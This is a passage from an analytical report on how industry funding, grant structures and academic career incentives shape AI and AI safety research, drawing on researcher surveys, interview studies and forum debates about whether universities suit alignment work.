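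The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of everyone who met that standard. Academics made up 73 percent of respondents, but this does not explain the majority. If half the respondents had worked at companies and each group had answered the same way, the overall figure would have been 70 percent instead of 74. The low participation is more worrying, because people annoyed by companies may have been more likely to reply. The survey also had no neutral option, so the 74 percent includes people with only a slight preference.

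Respondents could have agreed for different reasons. Michael and colleagues suggest two, neither of which involves paying professors: companies control the largest models, and their popular papers draw effort away from other subjects. The survey had no question about whether respondents had changed their own topics because of a company. It also closed five months before the release of ChatGPT, so it is a baseline rather than a guide to current opinion. The two newer surveys below covered research priorities and obstacles and did not repeat the question.

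### What safety researchers say they need

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists from universities, companies and civil society to rate 105 technical topics in AI safety and security. Only 53 replied, and each rated a few topics they knew well. For each topic, they scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that solving the topic's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

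All but one of the 53 respondents gave at least one topic a score of 4 or 5 on both statements. This is some evidence against the explanation that too few people could use more money. But the respondents were rating their own specialities, and many could expect to benefit from the funding. O'Brien and colleagues themselves list a shortage of skilled researchers among the field's bottlenecks.

Eight topics scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve in two years. Some were large engineering jobs, such as securing the supply of chips and software. The others were about understanding models deeply, including how to elicit the knowledge a model contains. That is close to the question of how people could check the honesty of a system more capable than they are. O'Brien and colleagues think these topics need bigger programmes that last several years. So at least some specialists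 believe that short grants suit open-ended questions badly, although very few people rated each topic, and only three rated the importance of the one that came first.

The ranking favours narrow projects. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a topic's "promise". A topic that scores 5 for importance and 2.5 for progress gets 12.5, while one that scores 4 on both gets 16, so a funder who followed the ranking would pick the less important topic. Six of the top ten topics were about better tests for dangerous capabilities, which suit a two-year grant. They acknowledge this effect and list the eight difficult topics separately for funders willing to make long-term bets. Still, researchers who advise funders in these terms could narrow a field even if companies had no influence on it.

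*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics what kept them from studying human subjects. Such studies can show, for example, whether a chatbot manipulates its users. The 93 respondents, 71 percent of them academics, rated each obstacle from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect).

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
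| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Difficulty finding participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

At face value, money matters much more than academic career incentives, but lack of time may partly reflect career pressure. A researcher who needs three papers this year has no time for a study whose participants take a year to recruit. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies but wanted to go back to computational benchmarks, because a few months' work on a benchmark would produce a finished result.

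Bo and colleagues also interviewed 17 researchers, and several described pressure from people they worked with. Four had supervisors or institutions that opposed human studies or saw little value in them. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theorist avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. None of these accounts involves company funding.

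The clearest case of a project that failed for lack of funds was a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI. The researcher had a complete proposal but lost a major grant and could not raise the estimated $300,000 it needed. That sum would use up an ordinary NSF grant of just under $100,000 a year for three years. Another interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, presumably excluding salaries. Two interviewees, however, said their laboratories supported them adequately, and one who reviews grant applications had noticed funders becoming more open to research on AI's effects on people.

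The researchers found most of their participants through a conference on safe and ethical AI, so people who had left the field, or never managed to enter it, were unlikely to be included. The ratings also apply only to studies with human participants. A mathematician who works on alignment has no participants to recruit and might rank career pressure first.

### How academics adapt to companies' interests

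Interviews give a better idea than surveys of how influence might work, though surveys can show how common an opinion is. *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) draws on interviews with 90 academics between May 2022 and March 2023. All belonged to university research networks in the United States, Britain and Australia that used AI in their branding.

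Some of these academics said they had adjusted their research to match companies' interests. They worried that this stifled promising ideas, and some protected their work by describing it in terms companies would like or by arguing for a broader definition of AI. Others depended on company money and were more afraid that companies would lose interest. Berman and colleagues do not say how many gave each answer.

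Much of the pressure to work with companies came from public funders and universities. They rewarded "impactful" research, which in practice meant applied work with outside partners, and promotion could depend on arranging such partnerships. One academic in the humanities and social sciences said they would look "more like a traditional humanities scholar" if they had followed their own interests, but they had made a pragmatic choice to build a career the university would recognise and a research agenda that could win funding.

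This person describes a treatment effect first-hand, saying that the prospect of money changed what they studied. But a public funder's criteria caused the change as much as any company's preferences did. Company influence and grant design can therefore work together, and a government that wanted to reduce company influence might have to start with its own calls for proposals.

Some researchers relabel their work without changing its topic. One academic described humanities researchers rebranding themselves as AI ethics specialists because companies and funders wanted such specialists. Another, a computer scientist, thought funders might find everyone deciding that their last ten years of work had been about AI. If many researchers do this, counts of grants and papers by topic will overstate the effect of money on research.

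Companies can also shape academic work through the standards of peer review. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), a master's dissertation, draws on interviews with 12 researchers at universities and companies in the United States, Canada and Britain. One academic complained that reviewers wanted to reject papers that had no experiments on Atari video games, a test made famous by Google's DeepMind. The reviewers may have had no connection to DeepMind, but they had come to think that meaningful research needed big results of that kind, which would have been expensive for a small laboratory to produce.

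A company researcher disagreed, saying that industry's interest had changed the course of very few academic projects. Another said that companies were now "dictating the tempo" of the field, but this researcher had felt more pressure at university, where they constantly had to produce papers and apply for funding. Companies may both set the pace for the field and leave some of their own staff freer than professors who have grants to renew.

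Company researchers can lose that freedom quickly. One of Work's interviewees was leaving for a university because their company had turned to outside clients and wanted short-term results. Another had returned to a university after their company laid off their whole research group, even though its members were well-known scientists. This person had far fewer resources there but could decide how to use them.

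Several of Work's company researchers thought that academics should leave commercial subjects alone and pursue big ideas with no obvious financial motive, though they recognised that such ideas were hard to fund. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) reports that AAAI 2020, a leading AI conference, held a formal debate on the same proposal. The proposal fits Nelson and Arrow's division of labour between companies and publicly funded science, but it works only if someone funds the academics' research.

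The proposal is also hard to follow when the neglected question is about a company's own product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies generate and control the data that scientists need to study their products' effects, and also fund much of the research. An academic studying whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier cannot avoid a subject in which the company has an interest.

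### Whether universities suit safety research

Some people who worry about AI doubt that universities are the right place to study it, whoever pays. Much of this argument takes place on internet forums popular with safety researchers. The views below are those of individual users, not funders' official positions.

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that peer-reviewed papers force researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems, and that universities provide mentoring that independent researchers lack. It acknowledges that experienced mentors are scarce. Better-defined problems might help, because a senior professor from another subject could start on one without first working out what the field is about.

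One commenter replied that the need to publish makes universities unsuitable, because it leads academics to study what they can do with current systems and to choose problems they can solve quickly, when the field needs a deeper understanding of its main difficulties. The commenter also thought universities were too slow and might take a hundred years to solve alignment when people need it solved in ten. Another user pointed out that companies and independent researchers had made much of the progress in one branch of interpretability, even though its problems were already well defined. A defender of universities answered that academics had invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's predictions.

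Researchers and funders disagree among themselves mainly about whether anyone can break alignment into well-defined parts yet. If so, the academic demand for concrete problems is useful, and many more people could contribute. Otherwise, researchers may solve an easier problem and mistake that for progress on alignment. One commenter who doubted that alignment can be broken down yet suspected that finding a useful simplification might be the hardest part of the job. Comparing the number of papers from universities and non-profits cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about which papers count as progress.

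*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a post by a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, drew a comment that serious computer science venues mostly want papers that either show that something works or use theory to explain something already observed. The commenter thought a student could write a dissertation on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, but could not imagine one on aligning a fully autonomous system with the interests of all humanity, because too few of its chapters would be publishable.

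Unconditional funding would not remove this obstacle, because the student would still need publications to get a job. Myers and Tham found that longer grants increased willingness to take risks more among tenured professors than among untenured ones, which is consistent with this. Some academics did propose speculative theory to the Alignment Project, which welcomed it, but they may already have had secure jobs.

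In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), Gabrielle Allen and Michela Taufer, professors at American universities, make a similar argument about computing research as a whole. They write that when promotion depends on winning grants, academics may reasonably pursue what is fundable over what they consider most important. They also stress the time that applying takes. The share of NSF applications that won a grant fell from 26 percent to 19 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, so an average researcher would need about five attempts per grant instead of four. Overhead payments do not reimburse the time spent on failed applications. Allen and Taufer present their argument as a concern to test through surveys and interviews, not as a finding.

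### Funders' reasons for choosing universities or avoiding them

Funders often cite talent and independence as reasons to support universities. Open Philanthropy hoped its grant to Russell's centre at Berkeley would attract more researchers to the field, and DARPA values universities for their deep research and future talent. A manager at a European non-profit told Bo and colleagues that the organisation pays for student fellowships at universities because human studies need ethical oversight and neutrality. Non-profits and companies often have no formal ethics review. The manager distrusted companies' evidence about their own models because companies have a commercial reason to make those models look robust.

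Universities also bring many disciplines together, which matters for questions about how AI affects people. One of Work's interviewees missed this after leaving for a company. But sharing a campus with philosophers and psychologists does not mean that computer scientists will talk to them. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than any other group, and several interviewees said their institutions did little to support such collaboration.

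The main arguments for funding other organisations are speed and focus. A non-profit can hire a team to work full time on one problem, while a professor also has to teach and a doctoral student has to finish a thesis. Lower overheads could be another argument, but a non-profit also pays for rent and administrators, so a funder would save less than a university's overhead rate suggests.

Funders may also trust their own circle more. Bo and colleagues interviewed a doctoral student who suspected "some prejudice" in the AI safety community, which tends to think that much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia. Grant records fit this suspicion but do not confirm it. For example, funders committed large sums to the non-profit FAR.AI in 2025, but they could have judged it the better investment on its merits.

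Commenters on the Amsterdam student's post gave philanthropists a different reason to look elsewhere, advising them to avoid projects likely to win an ordinary academic grant and to seek out work that mainstream reviewers dislike. The Future of Life Institute followed a similar principle in 2015, but it gave most of its grants for such work to academics. If philanthropists instead funded independent groups to do the unconventional projects, the research left at universities would look more conventional even if no professor had changed topic. This selection effect could easily be mistaken for evidence that universities make people cautious.

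One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that a university given an endowed professorship in AI safety would let its staff carry on as before and add "AGI safety" to their press releases. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) The commenter preferred to pay for a particular project led by a known professor, because a funder can at least judge the project on its merits. This is a serious argument for project grants over block funding, but the more closely a funder specifies the work to prevent relabelling, the less freedom researchers have to pursue open-ended questions.

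### Why these accounts can mislead

Researchers are not very good at judging what their colleagues think. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict one another's answers. On average, they expected 47 percent to agree that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in language technology, but only 17 percent did. They also underestimated, by more than 15 percentage points, how many colleagues thought companies had too much influence.

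Mistakes like these can affect research directly. As Michael and colleagues note, a young researcher may avoid an important topic because she wrongly believes that the community does not value it. If she then told an interviewer that her field had no interest in open-ended questions, her answer would accurately explain why she avoided the topic, even though she was wrong about the field.

Most of the 12 researchers whom Work interviewed thought that company hiring was cyclical and that many researchers would return to universities when businesses lost interest in machine learning. Instead, the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose to 77 percent in 2022 before beginning to fall.

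Almost everyone quoted here also has something to gain. Academics would like more grants, company scientists have reason to defend their employers, and independent researchers compete with universities for the same philanthropic money. People's views on whether money is short may depend on where they work, and two professors could disagree and both be right about their own departments. Allen and Taufer report that research spending at the best-funded tenth of American computing departments starts at $45.5 million a year, up from $28.5 million the year before, while spending at poorer departments hardly rose.

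The hardest problem with interviewing researchers is that they often do not know why they chose a topic. A professor might sincerely say that no company had influenced her, although she learned what counts as an interesting question during an internship at Google. Another might blame funders for steering him away from a subject he would have found too difficult anyway. An interviewer who accepted both accounts would miss the company's influence on the first professor and overstate the funders' influence on the second.
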